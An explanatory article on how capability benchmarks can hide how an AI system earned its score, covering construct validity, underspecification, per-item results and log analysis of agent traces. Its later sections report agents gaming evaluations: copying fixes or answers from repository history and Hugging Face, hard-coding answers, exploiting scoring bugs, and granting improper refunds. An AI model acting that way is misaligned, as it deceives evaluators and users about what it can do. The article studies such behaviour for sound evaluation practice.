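# Whether capability benchmarks can show how an AI system earned its score and whether the performance will last

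## What a benchmark score records and what it leaves out

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, especially large language models, which generate the text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematical problems, bugs in real software or errands on a mock shopping website, and the published result is usually the percentage of tasks a system got right. The conclusions anyone can draw from that percentage also depend on the system's process and the durability of its performance. Process means the steps and computation by which the system reached its results. Durability means whether it would do as well if someone repeated the test, altered it, gave it again later or replaced it with real work.

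Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, write that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, and that businesses and governments rely on them when bringing AI systems into core functions. Scores also have a formal role in European law. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and Article 51 refers to benchmarks as indicators for that classification, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning*. Under Recital 111, such benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a method for identifying these models from their scores on existing benchmarks.

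Many benchmarks are becoming less able to distinguish the best systems. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading scores bunch together near the top. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Among benchmarks less than two years old, the rate was already 42.9%. Hard tests can lose most of their room for improvement in months. Language models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real faults in Python software, rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A buyer choosing between systems with nearly equal scores needs other evidence.

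### From task to score

Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use tools to act over many steps. An agent opens files, runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. The invented example below follows one such test from task to score.

Suppose an open-source booking library counts the nights in a hotel stay by subtracting the arrival time from the departure time, dividing by 24 hours and rounding down. When the clocks go forward, one day has only 23 hours. A three-night stay across that day lasts 71 hours, which is 2.96 days, so the hotel bills the guest for two nights. A user reported the fault, the maintainers fixed it, and it later became one of 200 tasks in a benchmark. The task includes the user's report, a copy of the library from before the fix, and 142 tests that the agent does not see. Two of these tests fail because of the fault, while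 the other 140 already pass and should continue to pass.

A model cannot open a file on its own. It needs a scaffold, the prompts, tools and control loop that make it an agent. Here the scaffold gives the model the report and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It then feeds each result back until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit of 100 steps. The model and scaffold run inside the evaluation harness, the software that runs the test, records it and grades the result. (Some authors also call the scaffold a harness.) For each attempt, the harness starts from a fresh copy of the library and stores a trace, which is the record of the whole run, with its instructions, model outputs, tool calls, replies and grade.

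The grader, in this case a short program, then runs the hidden tests on the edited library. It records a 1 if the two failing tests now pass and the other 140 still pass, and a 0 otherwise. SWE-bench Verified applies the same rule. The harness averages the entries over all tasks, so an agent with 124 ones out of 200 scores 62% on the leaderboard.

Now let two agents attempt the booking task. The diagnosing agent writes a small script that books a stay across the clock change, sees the wrong count, traces it to the division and rewrites the calculation to compare calendar dates. This takes 31 steps. The copying agent looks through the repository's history, discovers that the benchmark's makers forgot to remove the later versions, finds the maintainers' own repair there and pastes it in. This takes 6 steps. Both edited libraries pass all 142 tests and both agents get a 1. (Agents have copied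 fixes from repository history in real evaluations too, as Kirgis and colleagues note.)

The 1 records only that the library ended up in a state that passes these tests. That is useful, because a grader that inspects the outcome does not have to rely on the agent's own account. Anthropic distinguishes the outcome, such as whether a reservation exists in the database, from what the agent writes at the end of a run, such as a message that it has booked a flight. But the 1 leaves out the script, the search through the history, the number of steps and the money spent, which are only in the trace, if anyone kept it. Many other ways of producing a passing library would have earned the same 1. Averaging removes more information, since a score of 62% does not identify which 124 tasks the agent passed.

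The 1 also gives no evidence about anything the grader did not check, a limit that *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) attributes to scores in general. No test in the example checks whether other programmers can read the new code or whether the diagnosing agent left its script in the repository. A 0 can also mislead. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

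A benchmark score also depends on how the model was tested. Epoch AI, an organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found that changing the scaffold, the software around the model, moved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, two models from 2025. Scores on simple question-and-answer tests vary too. When Epoch AI gave one model the 198 questions of the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond under different prompts and sampling settings, its average ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that spread was not statistically significant, so a six-point gap between two models on a test of that size may be noise.

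### Process and durability come apart

A sound process does not guarantee durable performance. Suppose the diagnosing agent repeatedly attempts the booking task and succeeds three times in four. In the other attempts, it misreads the output of its own script and edits the wrong function. Its method is what the benchmark's makers hoped to see, but its chance of succeeding on three independent attempts in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

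The copying agent, by contrast, passes every time until the benchmark's makers notice their mistake and delete the later versions from the repository. After that, it may never pass this task again. Copying is a shortcut, a way to earn the score without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

One trace is enough to expose the copying, but a trace of one successful run would not show that the diagnosing agent is unsteady. A hundred repetitions would show this, but they would also make the copying agent look like the better engineer. Assessing both process and durability therefore requires both traces and repeated runs.

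An average score can hide poor durability even when nobody takes a shortcut. Suppose two agents each score 50%, one by solving the same half of the tasks on every run and the other by having an even chance on every task. Users can learn which jobs to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering. They divide reliability into consistency across runs, robustness under changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that a failure does. They argue that all four are independent of raw capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be very reliable within its range. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability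 had brought only small improvements in reliability. Durability, as defined above, includes their consistency and robustness, and also covers whether performance lasts over time and carries over from the test to real use.

### From a score to a decision

Most people who read a benchmark score want to use it to make a decision. A company that sees an agent scored 62%, for example, wants to know whether to let it work on the company's booking software. Kirgis and colleagues describe the reasoning from score to decision as a chain of three inferences: from score to capability, from capability to usefulness in the real world, and from capability to safe and reliable deployment. Any one of these inferences can be wrong even if the other two are right.

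The copying agent's score of 1 is evidence that it can find an existing repair, but hardly any evidence that it can devise a new one. A score can also understate an agent's ability if a tool is missing, two sets of instructions conflict or the grader is too strict.

Even if the agent can diagnose faults, that capability may be of little use to the company. The company's software may be ten times larger than the library, its customers' reports vaguer, and its engineers unwilling to maintain code they cannot follow. A useful agent may also be unsafe. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same score, 0, as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) similarly divides "success" into whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether it made the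 right decision about committing to an action, and warns that one evaluator may track these three very differently.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss a fair objection to this attention to process under the motto "a win is a win". The objection is that a human engineer who finds and uses somebody else's repair has done the job well and saved the employer money, so an agent should not be marked down for doing the same. They reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so it matters whether the agent's success would survive a small change of scaffold, environment or model. That is right, but how much this matters depends on what the score is used to claim. The copying agent's pass is good evidence that it can find a known repair in a repository, but that evidence is of almost no use to a company whose faults nobody has repaired yet.

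Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article by four of the same researchers, gives the example of a puzzle website that ranks players by speed and tells them they are smarter than 95% of chief executives. Even if the site's stopwatch is accurate and gives the same player much the same time every day, which measurement theory calls reliability, the conclusion about intelligence does not follow from the times.

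On this view, validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a benchmark, so the same benchmark can support one conclusion but not another. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions goes only a little beyond that evidence, while claiming that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert goes much further and so needs more evidence. In the booking example, "this agent passed 62% of these tasks with this scaffold" needs little support beyond the harness's own records. "This agent can repair unfamiliar faults in Python libraries" needs reason to think that the 200 tasks are a fair sample, that the agent passed them by repairing faults rather than copying, and that it would pass them again.

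### What benchmark papers offer in support

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark builders supply such grounds. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, read those and kept 445. For each article, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark's authors claimed to measure, what tasks they used, how they scored them and what they concluded.

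Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence or argument that the benchmark had construct validity. Roughly 71 papers (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results. The rest gave readers no help in judging whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

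These figures describe what papers report, so they are better evidence of reporting habits than of how many benchmarks are invalid. The 53.4% may include papers with weak arguments for validity, and some papers that give no argument may still present good benchmarks. The coding also involved judgement. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything after 2024, which includes many of the agent tests now in use.

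Bean and colleagues also applied their criteria to one well-known benchmark, GSM8K, and judged it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics. Models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, so Bean and colleagues thought that contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, had probably helped raise scores over the years. They were more doubtful about treating a high score as a sign of general logical reasoning.

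## Why one score fits many explanations

A benchmark contains a finite number of tasks, and many different systems could give the same answers to them. Suppose a system has answered 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and only 20 more questions of the same kind exist. The system can be described as a rule that assigns one answer to every question. About 1.1 trillion rules (4 to the power of 20) match its 200 answers and differ only on the other 20. One of these rules gets all 20 right, and about 3.5 billion get all 20 wrong.

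The test results do not rule out these functions, although most are absurd and no realistic training method would produce them. Anyone who expects the system to do well on the remaining questions is relying on something else, such as knowledge of how its developers trained it, a record of its steps or the results of other tests. A published score rules out even fewer functions than the individual answers do, because a score of 62% on 200 tasks could come from more than 10^56 different sets of 124 passes.

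Even a complete list of a system's answers would not show how it produced them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two standard sorting procedures that return the same sorted list for every input but take different steps. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a related point about whether language models follow the norms their developers intend. A finite test can rule out some explanations, but it cannot distinguish among those that would produce the same behavior on that test.

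Behavioural scientists call it equifinality when different routes lead to the same outcome. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. It also describes a real case from robotics. On the usual walking benchmarks, a simple controller that repeated a fixed rhythm without reading any sensors was competitive with controllers that had learned by trial and error. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse, while the simple one kept working.

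### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block described the limiting case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the idea, associated with Alan Turing's imitation game, that being able to hold a sensible conversation is enough for intelligence. Block asked readers to imagine programmers who write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on.

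The machine Block imagined would pass any hour-long conversation test, yet he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies came from its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing behind it, which can't be identified from the behaviour alone.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because the table would be too large. If each word in a 100-word conversation had ten sensible successors, the table would need 10^100 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block's claim about the concept of intelligence requires only that the machine be logically possible, which is not evidence that any actual chatbot works this way. A real system that talks sensibly about subjects it has never encountered must use something far smaller than a complete table, so it must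 have learned some regularities. It is still unclear which ones it learned, and some regularities are unreliable outside the test.

The objection about size does not apply to a fixed benchmark. The answers to 200 multiple-choice questions fit in 200 characters, and a model that had memorised them would be a working version of Block's machine for that one test. Contamination is therefore a much bigger concern for public benchmarks than for tasks written after a model's training ended.

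### Training that leaves the choice open

Modern AI systems get their behaviour from training, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training often leaves important aspects of that behaviour undetermined. They call a training pipeline (the data, model design and training procedure together) underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which developers take from the same source as the training data but keep back for testing.

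D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.1, or about 10% a day, if β is 0.2 and infections last ten days, but also if β is 1.1 and they last one day. Both pairs fit the early data equally well. But under the standard equations, 15% of the population is infected at the peak with ten-day infections, and about 0.4% with one-day infections. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart. The pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its arbitrary starting value for D.

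A more familiar problem arises when a shortcut helps a model fit its training data better. In one case, doctors had drawn in surgical ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and an image classifier came to rely heavily on the ink. Any model that fits such data as well as possible will use the ink, so training another copy will not help. With underspecification, the shortcut fits the data no better than the intended method. Some copies learn one and some learn the other, and a developer who looks only at held-out accuracy cannot tell which a given copy has learned.

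The same thing happened with real medical data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Each predictor used a different selection of genetic variants, many of which are nearly interchangeable because they tend to occur together. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their accuracy varied far more on subjects in the study's "non-British" group. The predictors' rankings in the two groups were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.135 (1 would mean an identical ranking, 0 no relation).

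The clearest experiment on language is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen started with one pretrained version of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a verdict. On the standard test, MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

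McCoy and colleagues then gave all 100 copies a test called HANS, designed to detect shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. That often works, but it fails when the first sentence is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Across the whole category of items where shared words suggest the wrong answer, it ranged from 5% to 55%.

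Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so a copy that scored near 0% was consistently applying the wrong rule. The best copies scored only modestly above guessing, so they had not mastered the grammar either. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using features of syntax and the others as treating a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

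The exact ranges are specific to the models of that time. Developers now train much larger models on far broader data, and a company choosing a model picks from a few releases, not from 100 near-identical copies. Copies of a current model might vary less. The 2019 copies might also have varied more if the researchers had repeated BERT's original training for each one, as they suspected. But a standard test can still fail to reveal large differences between models, as it did when the copies' scores spanned only 1.2 points on that test and 66 points elsewhere.

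### Evidence about how test-takers answer

Designers of tests for people have long had to deal with right answers that come from the wrong method. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, list five kinds of evidence for a particular interpretation of a score: the test's content, the response processes of the people taking it, its internal structure, its relations to other measures, and the consequences of using it. Evidence from response processes concerns what people do when they answer. If a test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, for instance, its makers should find out whether pupils reason about the problems or apply a memorised procedure that happens to work on these items. They can ask pupils to explain their strategies, look at their rough work, or record response times and eye movements.

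The psychologist Samuel Messick included the same requirement in what he called the substantive aspect of validity. He held that a test needs both a theory of how people solve its tasks and evidence that test-takers actually use those processes.

The other kinds of evidence would not show that the agent copied the maintainers' repair from the booking library's history. Its benchmark could consist of real and varied software faults, which is good evidence of content. Its scores could also agree closely with those on other coding benchmarks, particularly if their makers had left the repairs in the history too. Only evidence about how the agent got its answers would count against reading the score as skill in diagnosis.

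Salaudeen and colleagues apply this tradition to AI, borrowing their definition of validity from the *Standards*. They first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, or a construct, an abstract property they must infer. "This model answers multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology accurately" is a claim about a criterion, which the science benchmark GPQA measures almost directly. To support the claim, the questions must cover the subject and the result must hold in other settings. "This model has general reasoning ability" is a claim about a construct, so it needs evidence that high scores reflect reasoning rather than, for example, memory.

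Their framework emphasises five forms of validity: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential. It does not list response processes separately. The closest requirement, under construct validity, is that a score should not merely track some unrelated ability, and researchers can meet it with correlations between scores alone. The omission matters more for AI systems than for people. An examiner knows roughly how pupils learn and how much they can memorise, and so can rule out many odd explanations without examining how the pupils reached their answers. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a new AI system, so direct evidence of process should count for more.

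### What results for each task add

Testers can reveal much about a system without looking inside it if they publish more than its average score. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In another case, an AI system beat six radiologists overall at detecting breast cancer, yet missed several cancers that all six had found. These misses hint that the system and the radiologists were responding to different features of the images, although the researchers who tested the system could not explain them.

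Such breakdowns need results for every item, which researchers seldom release. According to a 2018 analysis that Burnell and colleagues cite, only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. Even with full results, someone has to label the items, and an analyst who divides a small test into enough groups will eventually find a striking difference by chance.

Item-level results also make it possible to compare two systems' mistakes. If two students each score 80% but fail different questions, they probably do not work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues measure this with a statistic called error consistency. It starts from observed agreement, the share of items on which the two systems are either both right or both wrong. Two accurate systems will agree on many items by luck, so the formula subtracts the agreement to expect if their errors were independent:

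κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two systems each score 80% and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right on an item is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so their expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 70% of items, κ is 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. If they agree on 95%, κ is 0.27 / 0.32, or about 0.84. The accuracies are the same in both cases, but in the second the systems mostly fail the same items. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, a κ of 0.06 would mean that the systems agree on about 140 tasks when 136 are expected by chance, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

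Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare the image recognition errors of 16 standard neural networks and human volunteers. The networks made very similar errors to one another, more similar than people's errors were to each other. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the line drawings, networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image benchmark, did not reliably make more human-like errors.

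Similar errors do not prove a similar process, as the two sorting procedures suggest. On the standard test, any two BERT copies gave the same label to 93.1% of items on average. With accuracies of about 84%, expected agreement is 73%, so κ is at least 0.74. Despite this similarity, some copies handled swapped subjects and objects in opposite ways. Error consistency can only detect differences that the test items reveal.

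Low consistency can also be misread. Geirhos and colleagues treat a κ of zero as a sign that two systems use different strategies, but that assumes each system passes and fails largely the same tasks on every run. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would have a κ of about zero between two of its own runs. Testers should therefore compare a system with its own repeat before comparing it with another. If both systems get everything right on a saturated benchmark, κ is undefined because expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

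### What each task demands

Item-level results are more useful when researchers also describe what each item requires. Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation* (2025). They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand, such as a type of reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A language model uses the rubrics to rate every task on each scale, where 0 means that the task makes no such demand. The researchers look at how a system's success rate falls as a demand rises, and use the level at which it succeeds about half the time as a measure of its ability. They tried this on 15 language models and 63 tasks.

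Two models could both score 70% on a science test, with one failing mainly on questions that require obscure facts and the other on questions that require long calculations. The demand scales show this difference, which the average hides, and so support different predictions for the two models on, say, a legal task with many facts and no arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found that their demand levels predicted success on individual tasks better than methods that used the text of the tasks without such scales, especially for new tasks and new benchmarks.

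The scales could also help reveal a shortcut. An agent that diagnoses software faults should succeed less often as the faults get harder. The copying agent's success would depend on whether the repair was in the repository's history, so a similar success rate on easy and hard faults would be suspicious.

But the rubrics describe what a task demands of someone who solves it in the expected way. A model that has already seen the solution to a problem with five steps of reasoning needs only to recall it. Success at a high level on the reasoning scale is therefore evidence of reasoning only if the tester has another reason to think the model did not remember the answer or find it somewhere.

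### Predicting one benchmark from another

Models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, which would be unlikely if each benchmark measured a separate skill. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks. These scores covered only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and the researchers set out to predict the rest.

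Their method, BenchPress, predicts a score by combining the model's general level with the benchmark's general difficulty, then adding a correction built from two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. To test it, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from earlier models and five scores from each new model, and the median error was 4.83 points. BenchPress also put two models in the right order on a benchmark 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of the time when they included closer pairs.

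Two underlying factors account for most of the pattern. The larger one tracks overall capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The other separates benchmarks by subject, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other.

The larger factor may reflect a general ability that models use on every task, but the scores would look much the same if bigger models with more training data acquired more separate skills, or if developers prepared their models for the same familiar benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work that links the smaller factor to how much a model has trained on tasks like those in the benchmark. Good prediction across benchmarks therefore doesn't show how a model earned its scores.

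BenchPress also cannot reliably predict the scores of a model whose profile is not close to any other in the data, and a model that earned its scores by an unusual route could well be of that kind. The public scores also come from mixed sources and test settings. Running a predictable benchmark can still show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not conclude that such benchmarks are unnecessary.

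### When outcomes are enough

The view that "a win is a win", whatever the process, has some merit. A programmer who asks a model for a short piece of code, tests it and reads it through does not need to know how the model produced it. The same is true of a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that a test which reliably predicts results on another can be valid for that use, even when researchers dispute what ability it measures.

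HANS strengthens the objection because it is also an outcome test. McCoy and colleagues exposed the shortcut by scoring only answers, not internal steps. If more outcomes can reveal a bad process, perhaps testers should just collect more of them.

Testers often should write items that catch shortcuts, but somebody had to suspect the word-overlap shortcut before anyone could write items for it, and there are too many possible shortcuts to search without guidance. Evidence about process can suggest where to look. The copying agent's trace, for instance, would give a tester reason to check the repository's history. Process evidence has the same limit as any finite test, because it describes only the runs that someone examined. It is still useful because it rules out some explanations that fit the score.

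The objection holds when users can easily check each result, or when the work closely resembles the test and mistakes do little harm, but not when the score replaces checks that nobody will make. A hotel chain that lets an agent change its booking software unsupervised because it scored 62% is relying on the agent to handle faults unlike those in the benchmark, and has no chance to notice a shortcut before guests receive the wrong bill.

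Another defence of benchmarks is that they rank systems well even if they explain nothing. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has studied why benchmarks drove progress despite their faults, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo offers a way to test this defence by asking which property of a benchmark survives when conditions change: the order of the systems, the level of their scores, or the construct the scores are supposed to measure.

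Order is the least demanding of these, and it can be quite robust. When researchers rebuilt the test set for ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the ranking of models hardly changed. The BenchPress results also suggest that order is robust for models at least five points apart. Order is much less dependable when scores are close. The standard test could not usefully rank the 100 BERT copies by how well they handled grammar, and the British results were almost useless for ranking how well the genetic predictors worked on other people. Koyejo adds that a ranking can go wrong if some developers train for the test more than others, or if agents find ways to score without doing the task.

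Even if the ranking is correct, the best of several agents may not be good enough for the hotel chain. The chain needs to know roughly how many faults the agent will repair properly, and it can estimate that from the score only if the level of the score holds up on its own software. If the chain also wants to infer that the agent can diagnose faults nobody has seen before, it is making a claim about a construct, and neither the ranking nor the level of the score is sufficient evidence for that.

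How much evidence to ask for also depends on who a mistake would harm. Koyejo observes that a research team misled by a benchmark during development usually loses some of its own time and computing power. If a misleading benchmark result leads to a system's release, the harm usually falls on users who had no part in the test. A company can run a trial before committing to a system, but regulators often cannot, and the firms they regulate have a strong incentive to train for whichever test the rules specify.

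## What records of agents' actions show about how scores were earned

Somebody has to read an agent's trace to find out whether it repaired the booking library or copied the maintainers' repair. A person can read one 31-step trace in a few minutes, but a benchmark can produce thousands of traces, and a single trace may contain millions of words. Researchers have therefore developed log analysis, also called transcript analysis, in which a language model usually reads and labels the traces first and people check its labels.

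### Testing a claim against the traces

Kirgis and colleagues set out principles for this work. The analyst first chooses a claim specific enough to test. For the agent that scored 62% on the booking benchmark, "the agent devised the repairs in its 124 passing runs" can be checked, but "Did the agent cheat?" is too vague. The claim determines which mistakes the analyst can tolerate. Someone looking for agents that delete databases needs only a few confirmed cases and can check each by hand, so the search should flag anything doubtful. Someone estimating how much copying raised a score has to worry equally about missed cases and false alarms, because both distort the estimate.

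Next, the analyst checks that the traces contain everything the claim depends on. An agent's instructions can come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that supplies the model, and a trace may record only some of them. If it omits a rule against looking at later versions of the library, a reader cannot tell whether copying from them was allowed. The trace should also show what the grader received and how the score was determined. If a developer withholds part of the record, the analysis may have to stop here.

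The analyst then writes a rubric, a plain-language procedure for labelling each trace. It starts as a general question, which the analyst narrows while reading examples and noticing what could mislead a reader. For the booking benchmark, the rubric might label a run "copied" if the agent opened a later version of the library, submitted an edit that matches the repair there, and had not already worked out that repair itself.

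A judge model can now apply the rubric to all 200 traces, but its labels need checking against people's labels on traces that nobody used to write the rubric. This check measures precision, the share of the judge's flags that people confirm, and sensitivity (also called recall), the share of the cases people found that the judge also found.

Finally, the analyst compares the labels with the outcomes. Suppose the judge labels 50 of 200 runs as copied, and 48 of those passed (96%), compared with 76 of the other 150 (51%). This doesn't prove that copying caused the difference, since the tasks with a repair in the history may also have been easier. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. But if almost all the copied runs had failed, copying could hardly have inflated the score.

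The labels also allow three headline scores. The agent gets 62% if copied passes count, 51% if the analyst leaves out the copied runs, and 38% if copied passes count as failures. These scores measure different things, and if a leaderboard prints one without the rule behind it, readers can't tell that the analyst had to choose.

How evaluators classify the records of an agent's actions can greatly change its score. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports a "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes in half of its attempts. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it classified these records.

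### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra. The agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. They used results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They scored the models by pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all five independent attempts, averaged over tasks.

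To find out whether the benchmark underrated the agents, the researchers began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. These examples helped them write a rubric. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

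Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the mean pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Most of the rise from 20.8% to 40.0% comes from removing the faulty half of the benchmark, although Kirgis and colleagues describe it as capability that the original benchmark had failed to bring out. The original score is the average of the two halves, so if the sound half averages 40.0%, the faulty half must average 1.6%. When nobody can properly pass half the tasks, removing them doubles any score, whether from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, even though the agents do nothing differently. The result is strong evidence that the benchmark was faulty, and 40.0%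 is a better estimate of how the agents do on tasks that can be properly passed.

Discarding tasks partly because agents fail them would raise the average even if the tasks were sound. The check by hand and a separate review by a team at Amazon both guard against discarding sound tasks. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, for a κ of 0.64 after correcting for chance agreement. A second bias is harder to rule out because the rubric covered only failed runs and so could not reveal tasks that give credit for bad work. If some of the remaining 25 tasks do that, the 40.0% figure is too high.

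The judge models were useful for initial screening but poor at making final decisions. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 that the researchers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the faulty tasks and flagged nine that the researchers considered sound.

The same traces showed a difference between agents that did not appear in their scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is told to press for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a judge model to find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal.

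An agent that grants an improper refund will normally fail the task, so pass^5 already counts most of these runs as failures. But it gives a misread date the same weight, and improper refunds would matter far more to an airline whose customers learn that insisting gets them refunds. The factor of four is a rough estimate because it comes from only 13 tasks, but it gives the airline a reason to test for improper refunds on more tasks before deploying either agent.

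### Scores that were too high and too low

The τ-Bench faults mostly lowered scores, but other traces show agents earning points they should not have had. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used a judge model to help read the traces from four of the benchmarks. Some agents that were asked to answer questions by researching the web had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts public datasets, and copied the answers.

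The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described similar behaviour in *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025), according to Kirgis and colleagues. Agents taking a cybersecurity test found published solutions containing the exact answers. Others wrote programs that returned a fixed answer instead of calculating one, or exploited errors in the scoring code.

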